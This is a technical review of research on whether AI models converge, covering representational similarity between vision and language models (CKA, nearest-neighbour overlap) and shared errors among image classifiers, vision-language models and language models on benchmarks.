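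A stricter rule can only lower the scores, so the drop alone is weak evidence. The rise in scores with model size also flattened, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that models converge on relations between inputs, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

The global half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Three of the four links in model A's tree are nearest-neighbour links. In real pairs of vision and language models, about 88 percent of the links the trees shared were of this kind, so tree overlap mostly repeats the neighbour score for k = 1. The other shared links were more common than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increased with model size.

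They also found a problem with the calibration of CKA. The threshold follows the layers with the most effective dimensions, which need not be the layers that match best. If chance CKA in those layers grows faster with model size than the best match does, calibration can erase or reverse a trend. This table gives the rank correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models:

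| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families. The loss of the CKA trend is therefore weak evidence against global convergence. However, the fixed-layer results don't prove global convergence, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each and the results depend on how researchers prepare the data.

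The usual preparation cuts off extreme values before scaling each representation to the same length. Without the cut-off, the trend for BLOOMZ at the middle layer fell from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA. It also fell from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score, even though the neighbour trend had held up after calibration.

### Larger test sets, newer models and better captions

In a set of only 1,024 images, a photograph's ten nearest neighbours may not resemble it much. In a collection of millions, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with photographs of other cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with captions that name the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agreement persists when closer neighbours are available.

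The similarity between vision and language models mostly did not hold up on larger datasets. For one vision model and one language model, the score with k = 10 fell from 0.135 on 1,024 image–caption pairs to 0.008 on 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged sets, so the test was not impossibly hard.

When Koepke and colleagues let k, the number of neighbours compared, grow with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1 percent, the score stayed stable. On a million pairs, stronger language models did not match vision models better with k = 10, but they did with the nearest 1 percent. The original experiment used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1 percent, so it had measured agreement on broad similarity.

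Shi and colleagues saw the same drop on sets of up to 16,384 images. They attribute at least part of it to scale, because with k fixed, an image's k nearest neighbors get closer to it as the set grows. The two papers differ on what this implies for the hypothesis, but their measurements are compatible. Vision and language models agree on which inputs are broadly similar, but hardly at all on which are closest.

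Koepke and colleagues also used 55 language models to check whether the 2024 trend had continued. When they ranked the models by tests of knowledge and reasoning, similarity to vision models levelled off among the newer language models. The trend partly continued when they used measures closer to ordinary text prediction.

Poor captions may account for some of the levelling off. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models on several sets of captioned images. The correlation between a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more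 than their length.

This does not fully answer Koepke and colleagues. The 21 models include old, weak ones, so a correlation across the whole group can stay high even if the newest models have stopped becoming more similar to vision models. Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, so their result again concerns broad similarity. The correlation was strong for a test of science questions (0.73) but not significant for a test of school mathematics.

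Even a good caption is only one of many possible descriptions. One person mentions the dog and another the snow, and a language model may represent the two sentences quite differently. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, used several captions of each image to separate this variation from real differences between models:

observed CKA = corrected CKA × image reliability × text reliability

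Reliability is 1 if a model represents all descriptions of a scene identically, and lower if its representations vary. If corrected CKA is 0.6, with an image reliability of 1 and a text reliability of 0.5, a test that uses one caption per scene will give a CKA of only 0.3.

On a standard set of captioned photographs, text reliability ranged from 0.23 to 0.80 across 16 language models. For 11 of these models, CKA with a vision model ranged from 0.27 to 0.52 before correction and from 0.64 to 0.67 after. Much of the apparent difference between these models came from how sensitive they were to wording.

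The correction and other measurement choices can also change the direction of a trend within one model family. In the Pythia family, observed CKA fell as models grew, largely because text reliability fell. After correction, the direction of the trend depended on the dataset. Shi and colleagues had found that CKA rose with size in the same family, using other data and the best-matching layers.

### How much is shared, and by which models

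Models that work with the same kind of input resemble each other much more than vision models resemble language models. In tests by Herbst and colleagues, two vision models or two language models shared about five of ten neighbours. The best pairings of a vision model with a language model shared just over three when the captions were good.

The size of the gap depends on the measure. On a set of everyday photographs with long captions, Koepke and colleagues found that CKA between vision and language models was 83 to 92 percent as high as between vision models. When they ranked all pairs of inputs by distance in each model and correlated the rankings, the figure was 51 to 58 percent. CKA gives most weight to a few broad distinctions, which the models share, while the ranking also reflects finer ones.

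Similarity also varies with the stage of processing. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. The similarity of their representations, measured by CKA, averaged 0.875 before the models' decisions and 0.274 after them. These averages do not show whether stronger models are more alike at either stage.

Design may also limit convergence. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained systems to predict how a scene changes after an action. Each system received its images through a different ready-made vision model. Systems whose vision models were transformers, the design behind most current language models, generally grew more alike during training. The one that used a ResNet, an older design, remained less similar to the others.

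Li and colleagues attribute this to the design. But the ResNet system also performed worst on four of the five tasks, and the Anna Karenina idea predicts that a weak model will be unlike the others.

The evidence is strongest for convergence on broad similarity. In sets of about 1,000 captioned images, more capable language models tend to share more nearest neighbours with vision models. The overlap is one or two neighbours in ten with Wikipedia captions and about three in ten with better captions. Vision and language models match much less on fine distinctions, and whether they are converging on distances is unsettled. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models whose internal representations outside researchers can inspect, which excludes the most capable systems of late 2026.

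## Shared errors among image classifiers

Studies in 2019 and 2020, before the current debate over representations, established that image classifiers share far more errors than independent models of the same accuracies would. It is harder to tell whether this overlap grows as classifiers improve, because most later studies compare models with people rather than with each other.

### Early evidence from ImageNet

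ImageNet is a public collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For years, researchers tested new classifiers on the same 50,000 of its images. So many attempts created a risk that some models would score well by luck. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) argued in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that the similarity of the models reduced this risk. Testing a hundred near-copies of a model gives hardly more chances of a lucky score than testing one, because they get nearly all the same images right and wrong.

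Mania and colleagues compared 66 classifiers (2,145 pairs). On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images, compared with 62 percent for independent models of the same accuracies. Putting these averages into the formula for error consistency (κ) gives about 0.6. The models ranged from AlexNet, a 2012 network, to much deeper and more accurate ones, so the similarity extended beyond a single design. They also found high similarity on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, among models produced by automated searches over designs and training settings. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) reports that even the CIFAR-10 networks with the fewest shared errors shared many more than chance would produce.

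In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), Mania and Sra compared the same 66 ImageNet models in pairs. For each pair, they calculated the dominance probability, which is the share of images that the weaker model gets right and the better one gets wrong. It was below 9 percent for every pair and below 5 percent for 76 percent of pairs. If the better model is 76 percent accurate, a dominance probability of 5 percent means that the weaker one is right on about a fifth of the better one's errors. If the two models' errors were independent, a weaker model with 75 percent accuracy would be right on three quarters of them.

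The dominance probability fell as the gap in accuracy grew. Mania and Sra inferred that the more accurate a model is, the more it dominates weaker ones. Independent models would show a similar decline, however, so the decline alone doesn't show convergence. In their own example, two independent models with accuracies of 60 and 70 percent have a dominance probability of 18 percent. With accuracies of 60 and 80 percent, it is 12 percent, because the better model gets fewer images wrong, which leaves fewer that only the weaker one gets right.

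A low dominance probability is even compatible with falling error consistency. Suppose two models have the same accuracy p, and each is right on a share d of the images while the other is wrong. Then:

κ = 1 − d/(p(1 − p))

If d stays at 5 percent while both models improve, κ drops:

| Accuracy of both models | Share of each model's errors that the other gets right | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12.5% | 0.79 |
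| 75% | 20% | 0.73 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.44 |

The early ImageNet results are therefore strong evidence that classifiers shared errors, but they do not show that better classifiers shared more of them.

### Networks compared with people

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether 16 convolutional neural networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects the way people do. These networks scan an image with small learned filters. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as car, dog or chair.

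People and networks were both about 96 percent accurate on ordinary photographs, which left few errors to compare. Geirhos and colleagues therefore added three kinds of altered image: 160 silhouettes, 160 line drawings and 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Ten people judged each kind.

On all three kinds, the networks were less accurate than people but more consistent with one another, so high error consistency evidently does not require high accuracy. On silhouettes, for example, the networks averaged 54 percent accuracy and people averaged 75 percent.

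The contrast was especially large on cue-conflict images. The table includes CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its developers had modelled on the visual system of the primate brain:

| Pair | κ on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50, a standard network | 0.711 |
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |

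Networks of the same design were more consistent with each other on average, but κ was high across designs too. The highest value on line drawings, 0.793, came from two networks with different patterns of connection, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. This value is probably somewhat too high because it is the largest of many estimates from only 160 images.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks used fairly similar strategies and that people's strategies differed from the networks'. The evidence for the first conclusion is weaker, because images that are trivial or impossible for any network would also raise κ between networks.

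They tested for a trend with accuracy only in the comparison with people. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were more consistent with people on silhouettes, less consistent on ordinary photographs, and no more consistent on cue-conflict images or line drawings. The result for photographs is the least certain because it rests on two people and very few errors.

### Different training, different errors

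Most of the classifiers in these early studies had learned from ImageNet's labels by similar methods. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) examined whether this shared training made the classifiers similar. By then, some models had reached comparable accuracy through contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell matching pairs of inputs from mismatched ones. CLIP and ALIGN, for instance, learned to match images with text from the web.

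Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared 82 models with a base model, a ResNet-50. Some differed from it only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Others differed in training settings (51 models), architecture (17), training method (2) or training data (12). For each pair, they calculated the share of images that exactly one of the two models got right.

The share of images that two models both get right or both get wrong normally depends on their accuracy, so most of the comparisons use only models with 74 to 78 percent accuracy on ImageNet. For independent models in this range, the expected share varies only from about 0.62 to 0.66. Large differences in the observed share must therefore come from something other than accuracy.

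The overlap in errors was highest between copies of the same model trained from different random starts. It fell progressively with changes to the settings, architecture, training method and training data. Models with the same accuracy can evidently make quite different errors.

Combining models confirmed this. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues adjusted each model's confidence to match its accuracy more closely, then combined the predictions so that the more confident model usually prevailed where the two disagreed. The ResNet-50 was 76.5 percent accurate and a version of ALIGN 75.5 percent, but together they reached 83.4 percent.

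The combination worked partly because differently trained models were confident about different images. A version of CLIP did better on images of human-made objects, while the ResNet-50 did better on images of nature. When two models differed only in their random initialization, neither was noticeably more confident on the images that it alone got right.

Weaker models could also correct stronger ones. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started with a model that was 82.9 percent accurate and, by adding only models below 78 percent, raised accuracy to as much as 86.7 percent. The earlier finding that better models seldom miss what weaker ones get right held among 66 models with largely similar training, but a weaker model trained differently can still correct many of a stronger one's errors.

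The study does not isolate the effect of training data, because the models with the least overlap tended to differ from the base model in both data and method. Its main comparisons also all involve the same ResNet-50, so they show that a model with web-scale training makes different errors from a standard ImageNet model, but not whether two web-scale models make different errors from each other. The second comparison matters more for recent systems, because if developers all train on similar web data, new models' errors could become more alike even as they diverge from those of older models.

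### Consistency with people since 2020

Later studies extended the human comparison to many more models. One widely used benchmark, model-vs-human, covers 52 models and 17 kinds of image distortion, usually with four to six people per distortion. It gives each model one score by averaging κ over people, distortion levels and kinds of distortion. Klein and colleagues resampled the responses to check how reliable these scores were.

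People were still more consistent with one another than models were with people. Each model's confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so adjacent places meant little. But the broad order was fairly stable, as the resampled rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the original. The best model was a version of CLIP. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten could have been second.

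Klein and colleagues also point out that people in these experiments were closer to one another in accuracy than models were to people. Because of the cap on κ, that alone could make scores somewhat higher between people than between models and people.

Recent models complicate the comparison further because they often outperform people. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on six artificial distortions. These were designed to be rare even in huge web collections, so that models would not already have been trained on them. One distortion rebuilds the image from small tiles of other pictures, and another covers it with geometric shapes. Nineteen people gave 11,400 responses in a laboratory.

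The best models matched or beat the best people, but κ between models and people ranged only from 0 to 0.4, similar to the range for older models on other images. Li, Klein and colleagues inferred that better performance had not made models more human-like. The accuracy gap probably explains some of the low values, since the best models far outperformed people on three of the six distortions.

Image difficulty also affects how consistent errors are. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) regrouped the model-vs-human images by how much each distortion reduced human accuracy. On moderately difficult images, the images people got wrong were more consistent from person to person than between people and models. But when a person and a model were both wrong, several models chose the same wrong category nearly as often as another person did. On the hardest images, where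 people were guessing, even consistency between people largely disappeared. Any trend in κ across tests may therefore reflect the difficulty of the images as much as differences between the models.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) is the most recent broad comparison. It covers 45 models, 23 of them closed commercial systems such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It is about Gestalt grouping, the human tendency to organise separate parts into wholes. κ could be calculated for only one of its four tasks, in which models were asked to recognise 80 of the silhouettes from the earlier experiments, for which the responses of ten people were available.

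Thirty-four models were more accurate than the human average of 71.9 percent, but only four matched or exceeded the κ of 0.489 between people. Across all 45 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and κ was 0.38. Much of this modest correlation comes from the less accurate models. BEiT, an image model, was only 36 percent accurate on the task, so its κ could not have been above about 0.36 however human-like its errors were. Among the 23 closed systems, the correlation calculated from the published figures is close to zero.

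Nor did successive versions from one developer improve steadily:

| | Accuracy on silhouettes | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 0.431 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |

With only 80 images, many such differences could be due to chance. The results are better evidence against a strong general link between accuracy and human-like errors than they are for any particular ranking.

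None of this determines how consistent the models are with each other. ResNet-50 and CORnet-S had a κ of 0.711 together although each was below 0.07 with people. Consistency with people restricts how different two models can be only if it is very high. Suppose the models' records of right and wrong answers have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the share of people who get each image right. The correlation between the two models then cannot be lower than

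r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Athreya and Malladi report a correlation of 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.53 for SigLIP, a model that learned from images paired with text. If two models each had a correlation of 0.81, their correlation with each other would be at least 0.31. For two models at 0.53, the minimum is −0.44, which rules out little. Consistency between models could therefore rise or fall while their consistency with people stays flat.

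### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a question as input and answer in words. A few studies from 2026 compare these models' errors directly and again find substantial overlap.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 such models from eight families on roughly 20,000 questions about everyday photographs. The average error correlation (ρ) was 0.67 for two models from the same family and 0.53 for two from different families. As a group, the 17 models carried about as much information as three independent ones, though all 17 failed together on only 1.1 percent of the questions.

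Some models within families were near-copies. For example, three of the five in the largest family were fine-tuned versions of the same model. The average correlation across families is more informative, but unequal accuracies affect it. The best model scored 86.3 percent and the worst 60.4 percent. If answers were scored only as right or wrong, ρ for those two could not exceed 0.49. Equally accurate models from different families may therefore be more correlated than the average suggests.

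Three small commercial models also shared many errors. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku 17,056 image questions, three times each. They counted a model as wrong on a question only if it failed all three times, which excludes many random errors.

For each pair of models, both were wrong on 32 to 37 percent of the questions that at least one got wrong. This measure does not correct for chance. If each model got 20 percent of the questions wrong, independent errors would give 11 percent, and an observed value of 35 percent would correspond to a κ of about 0.4.

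Hou and colleagues then had GPT-5 assign each error to one of 12 types, such as miscounting or misreading text. When two models failed on the same question, their errors were the same type 71 to 76 percent of the time. Hou and colleagues took this to mean that the models tend to fail for the same reason, but the evidence is weaker than that because two models can miscount for different reasons. Each question also limits which types of error are likely, and common types often match by chance. If 60 percent of each model's errors were miscounts, the types would match at least 36 percent of the time even if they were independent.

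Comparisons between models also need a baseline for how consistent each model is with itself, since many vary from one run to the next. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) measures this on a task where models follow a path through an image and report a sequence of eight colours. Six models each completed three runs on 300 images. Between runs of the same model, κ ranged from 0.64 for Kimi-K3 to 0.96 for GLM-4.6V. When both runs failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42 to 74 percent of the time.

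The same κ can therefore mean different things for different models. On this task, a model with a κ of 0.64 to Kimi-K3 would be as consistent with it as Kimi-K3 was with itself, but a model with the same κ to GLM-4.6V would be much less consistent with it than GLM-4.6V was with itself. If newer models vary less between runs, κ between them could rise for that reason alone.

There is less evidence on identical wrong answers. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) examines wrong answers on original and altered versions of 500 images. It compares wrong answers that at least three quarters of the models from other families also gave with those that at most a quarter gave. The rarely shared answers were nearly five times as common. Widespread agreement on one wrong answer was therefore far from typical, although weak models may account for many of the rarely shared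 answers because they make more errors overall.

Under one group of image changes, models repeated widely shared wrong answers 61 percent of the time and rarely shared ones 27 percent of the time. Under another, larger group of changes, the figures were 19 and 6 percent. This fits the idea that shared errors are systematic, but the comparison does not control for how confident the models were, and some of the labels may be wrong.

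### Does error consistency rise with accuracy?

The available evidence does not show whether error consistency between vision models rises, falls or stays flat as accuracy increases. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured this trend in current vision or vision-language models. Bugaud's 17 models differ widely in accuracy, but the reported averages group them by family. Hou and colleagues compare only three models, and the larger studies of accuracy and κ compare models with people.

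The older results do not settle the question, even indirectly. Mania and Sra's finding about dominance is compatible with either a rise or a fall in κ. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues show that training can change the error overlap, but they deliberately held accuracy nearly constant.

Their finding also exposes a problem with comparing old and new models, because accuracy and training have changed together. If recent models are less consistent with one another than the ImageNet networks of 2019, higher accuracy could still be making errors more alike, with more varied training hiding the effect. If they are more consistent, the cause could be training on similar web collections. A convincing test would need to compare pairs of models at several levels of accuracy, with the two models in each pair about equally accurate and the differences in training similar at every level.

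The test would also need images on which the best models still fail. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) tested nine vision-language models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 images. The recent models almost never missed, misidentified or invented objects in their descriptions, which leaves too few errors for a reliable comparison.

Distorted images can solve this problem. LAION-C has 4,368 images for each distortion at each of its five levels. One large model scored 99.8 percent on ordinary photographs in the same 16 categories, but 45 percent on the mosaic distortion and 25 percent on images covered with stickers. At moderate accuracies, that many images would give a confidence interval for κ about 0.06 wide, narrow enough to detect a fairly small trend. Researchers would need to compare weak and strong models on the same images, because Xu and colleagues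 found that κ also changes with difficulty.

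## Shared errors among language models

Language models allow a more direct test of error convergence than image classifiers do, because public leaderboards record how hundreds of models, weak and strong, answered the same questions. Two studies from 2025 used these records, and both concluded that better models make more similar mistakes. The 2026 studies discussed here confirm that newer models share many errors, but they do not compare weaker and stronger models.

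### Matching wrong answers on two leaderboards

Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 academic questions, most with ten options. In all 666 pairs, the two models gave the same wrong answer more often than they would have by choosing randomly among the wrong options. All 37 models missed 160 of the questions, but they often gave different wrong answers. The share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer to each of these questions ranged fairly evenly from 23 percent, roughly the chance level, to 100 percent. Six of the seven questions with near-unanimous wrong answers had a wrong answer key or more than one correct option, so they are weaker evidence of shared error than they appear.

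Kim and colleagues made a much larger comparison, using 349 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and 71 from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. The Hugging Face models are all available for download, and many are versions modified by individual users. HELM also covers closed commercial models. The Hugging Face models answered MMLU-Pro, and the HELM models answered 14,042 four-option questions from MMLU, the older and easier test on which MMLU-Pro is based.

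When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. On the HELM leaderboard, the figures were 60 and 33 percent. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on HELM exceeded the chance rate.

Tempting wrong options could account for much of this excess, so differences between pairs are more informative than the averages.

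Some of the matches have an obvious explanation. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which adds vision to a text model, gave the same wrong answer on 97 percent of the questions they both missed. But the closest match on HELM that Kim and colleagues single out was between models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3. Both models missed about 22 percent of all questions, or roughly 3,100, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of those, which is all but about four.

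Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. Separate development is a poor explanation for such a close match. A common origin or a mistake in the leaderboard's records seems more likely, although no public evidence establishes either. Whatever the cause, two models listed under different developers may not be independent.

### Which models match most

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that uses features of two models to predict how often they give the same wrong answer. With the other features held constant, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to this rate on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on HELM. A shared architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. The HELM analysis could not include architecture because developers of closed models often keep it secret.

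Accuracy also mattered. The table below gives the rates that the regressions predict for two models from different developers and, on Hugging Face, with different architectures. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average accuracy. The "both wrong" columns give the same-wrong-answer rate. The "either wrong" columns give identical wrong answers as a share of the questions that at least one model missed.

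| Accuracy of the two models | Hugging Face, both wrong | Hugging Face, either wrong | HELM, both wrong | HELM, either wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 39% | 26% | 52% | 23% |
| Both average | 40% | 24% | 60% | 24% |
| One low, one high | 38% | 22% | 58% | 20% |
| Both high | 45% | 26% | 74% | 32% |

When two strong models both failed a question, they gave the same wrong answer more often than two weak models did, by 6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 22 on HELM. Kim and colleagues infer from this that models' errors are converging as the models improve.

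The "either wrong" rates give less support to that conclusion. Strong pairs still have the higher rate on HELM, but on Hugging Face strong and weak pairs both have a rate of 26 percent. There, neither model's accuracy has a reliable effect on its own, but the product of the two accuracies does. Here, that means models of similar accuracy match more often than models of unequal accuracy, whether both are strong or both are weak.

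The two rates can also separate how often both models miss the same question from how often they then give the same wrong answer. Dividing the "either wrong" rate by the "both wrong" rate gives J, the share of questions both models missed among those at least one missed. If each model misses a share e of all questions, both miss a share 2eJ/(1 + J), and κ can be calculated from this share and e.

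On Hugging Face, J is 0.66 for weak pairs and 0.58 for strong ones. If their accuracies are roughly 40 and 55 percent, κ is about 0.5 for both. On HELM, with accuracies of about 60 and 80 percent, κ rises from 0.36 to 0.51. These rough estimates, based on fitted averages, suggest that better models on HELM failed on the same questions more often, relative to chance, and gave the same wrong answer more often when both failed. On Hugging Face, only the second tendency increased.

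Kim and colleagues acknowledge a possible explanation for a rise in matching errors alone. Some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and more accurate models may be more likely to give them. Two strong models could then give the same nearly correct answer without sharing any particular flaw.

In Kim and colleagues' third dataset, on hiring, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand and defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and theirs. For two models of average accuracy from different developers, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was higher for models whose ratings were closer to the human ones.

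The applicant ratings are weaker evidence than the leaderboard results, because every model's error is measured against the same human rating. If the rater was too generous to one applicant, all the models will seem too harsh on that applicant. Suppose the random errors in the human ratings have the same variance as each model's own errors. The measured errors of two models would then have a correlation of 0.5, even if the models' own errors were unrelated. If better models' own errors had half that variance and were still unrelated, the correlation would rise to 0.67.

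### The rise across accuracy bands

Goel and colleagues avoided some of these problems. They sorted 130 official releases from the same Hugging Face leaderboard into five accuracy bands and compared each model only with models in its own band from other developers. The bands keep the accuracies of compared models fairly close, which limits the effect of the cap on κ and similar measures. Excluding models from the same developer removes most near-copies, though a pair like Google's and Writer's would remain.

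Average CAPA rose strongly with model accuracy on both tests in the study, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). The same trend appeared within individual subjects and tasks. In preliminary checks, similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

This study is the most direct test of the claim that language models converge on the same errors. Its main weakness is that CAPA can rise for several reasons. One is that models become more confident, but this is unlikely to explain the whole rise because other measures show similar trends.

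The rise appears to conflict with the flat κ estimated above from the same leaderboard. One reason may be that CAPA rises when models give the same answer more often, even if they do not fail together more often. Another may be that the 349 models of Kim and colleagues come from the most accurate quarter of the leaderboard, which makes a trend with accuracy harder to detect.

The two studies also share some data, because both use MMLU-Pro answers from the same leaderboard. Only HELM, the résumé ratings and Big-Bench Hard provide separate evidence.

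Both are also dated, since their newest models are from around the end of 2024. These include Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 on Hugging Face, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on HELM. Most of the 349 Hugging Face models answered between 35 and 60 percent of the questions correctly, and a trend among such models may not hold for those that miss only one question in twenty. The models in these tests also picked an option directly, whereas many newer ones first work through the problem in writing.

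### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen studied more recent models, in June 2026. The 67 models came from 21 providers and included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4, along with much smaller and older ones such as Llama 3.1 8B. Chen measured the all-wrong rate (β) on several tests, some of them with only part of the pool:

| Test | Answer format | Models | Questions | Missed by all models | 95% interval |
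|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Open | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 3.0–8.1% |
| MATH-Hard (harder problems of the same kind) | Open | 67 | 298 | 13 (4.4%) | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | Program | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 2.6–17.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Open | 18 | 79 | 10 (12.7%) | 6.2–22.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0–3% |

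On MATH-500, the average pairwise correlation predicted only 2.1 percent, or about seven joint failures rather than 17. Chen also used a separate correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs, but this raised the prediction only to 2.3 percent, or about eight.

The gap matters because most studies report only pairwise figures. Anyone who extrapolated from them would expect nearly 98 percent of the problems to be solved by at least one model in a large pool. The true figure was 94.8 percent, which is also the highest accuracy any vote or router could reach. The prediction error grew with the size of the pool when Chen drew random groups from the 67 models. The predicted and observed rates at which every model failed agreed for groups of two, but for the full pool the observed rate was 2.5 times the prediction. A fixed set of problems that no model can solve would produce this pattern.

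The size of the gap is quite uncertain. The ratio is 2.5, with a 90 percent interval of 1.7 to 3.4, and the difference amounts to nine or ten problems. The gap would disappear if that many problems had errors in the answer key, or correct answers that the grading program rejected. An earlier version of the program misjudged the models' accuracy by an average of 5 percentage points before Chen corrected it.

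The other tests also had more joint failures than predicted. On MATH-Hard, the ratio of observed to predicted joint failures was 8.3, but mainly because lower correlations made the predicted rate very small. With the same correlation as on MATH-500, the ratio would have been 3.3. For programming, the ratio was 3.1 (90 percent interval 1.5 to 6.2), based on only five problems.

The choice of models may have increased the number of joint failures. Chen excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best of the 67 models scored 83.6 percent on MATH-500, which is low for leading models of 2026 on school-level competition problems. A reasoning model might well have solved some of the 17 problems.

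Chen writes that the best models "increasingly fail alike" on open-ended tasks. The data show that the models tested share more failures than pairwise figures imply. They do not establish an increase, because they come from one pool of models at one time.

### The same wrong option in a law test

In the Colombian law study by Manrique and colleagues, failing models gave the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. The all-wrong rate does not measure this agreement. The study's 15 models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

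Manrique and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the 87 percent or report what figure chance would produce. If it is an average over pairs of failing models, random choice among three wrong options would give 33 percent. If it is instead the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, chance would give a much higher figure. A question that only one model missed would count as 100 percent, and random choice would average 67 percent with two failing models and 63 percent with three. The reported figure is high on either reading, but it is not safe to compare it with the 60 percent on HELM.

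All 15 models were right on 95 of the 305 questions, and all were wrong on only five, some of which were ambiguous or depended on a document the models had not received. On the other 205, some models were right and others wrong. Those that were wrong tended to choose the same option, which helps explain why the majority vote did worse than the best single model.

Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave identical answers. The four most accurate models, from four different developers, formed a tight cluster, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers interpret this as a sign that agreement between models depends more on shared competence than on shared origins.

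However, the clustering is based on how often models give the same answer, right or wrong, so it is not evidence that they converge on the same errors. Even if their errors were independent, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would give identical answers on about 79 percent of the questions, because both are usually right. The two weakest models would agree on only about 40 percent.

### Evidence against full convergence

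If the errors of different models had fully converged, two models would differ no more than two runs of the same model. Chen tested something close to this on MMLU-Pro. Repeated answers from the best model had an error correlation (ρ) of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between six different models of roughly similar accuracy. Groups of three different models were also more accurate than three answers from the best model, by 2.7 percentage points on average. On MATH-500, where the different models had a correlation of 0.59, the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

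*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) found a similar contrast. In the study, 28 models each approved or rejected 1,557 items four times. The items were factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The median tetrachoric correlation (the correlation of the hidden scores behind right and wrong answers) was 1.00 between runs of the same model, while the average between downloadable models from different families was about 0.6.

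Model family made little difference to shared errors in either study. After adjusting for capability and task type, Li and Hai found no reliable link between family and shared errors on items the models should have rejected. Among 15 models, Chen found an average ρ of 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them on MMLU-Pro, and 0.53 within and 0.46 across on a mixture of easier tests. Most of the overlap in errors therefore also appeared between models from different companies.

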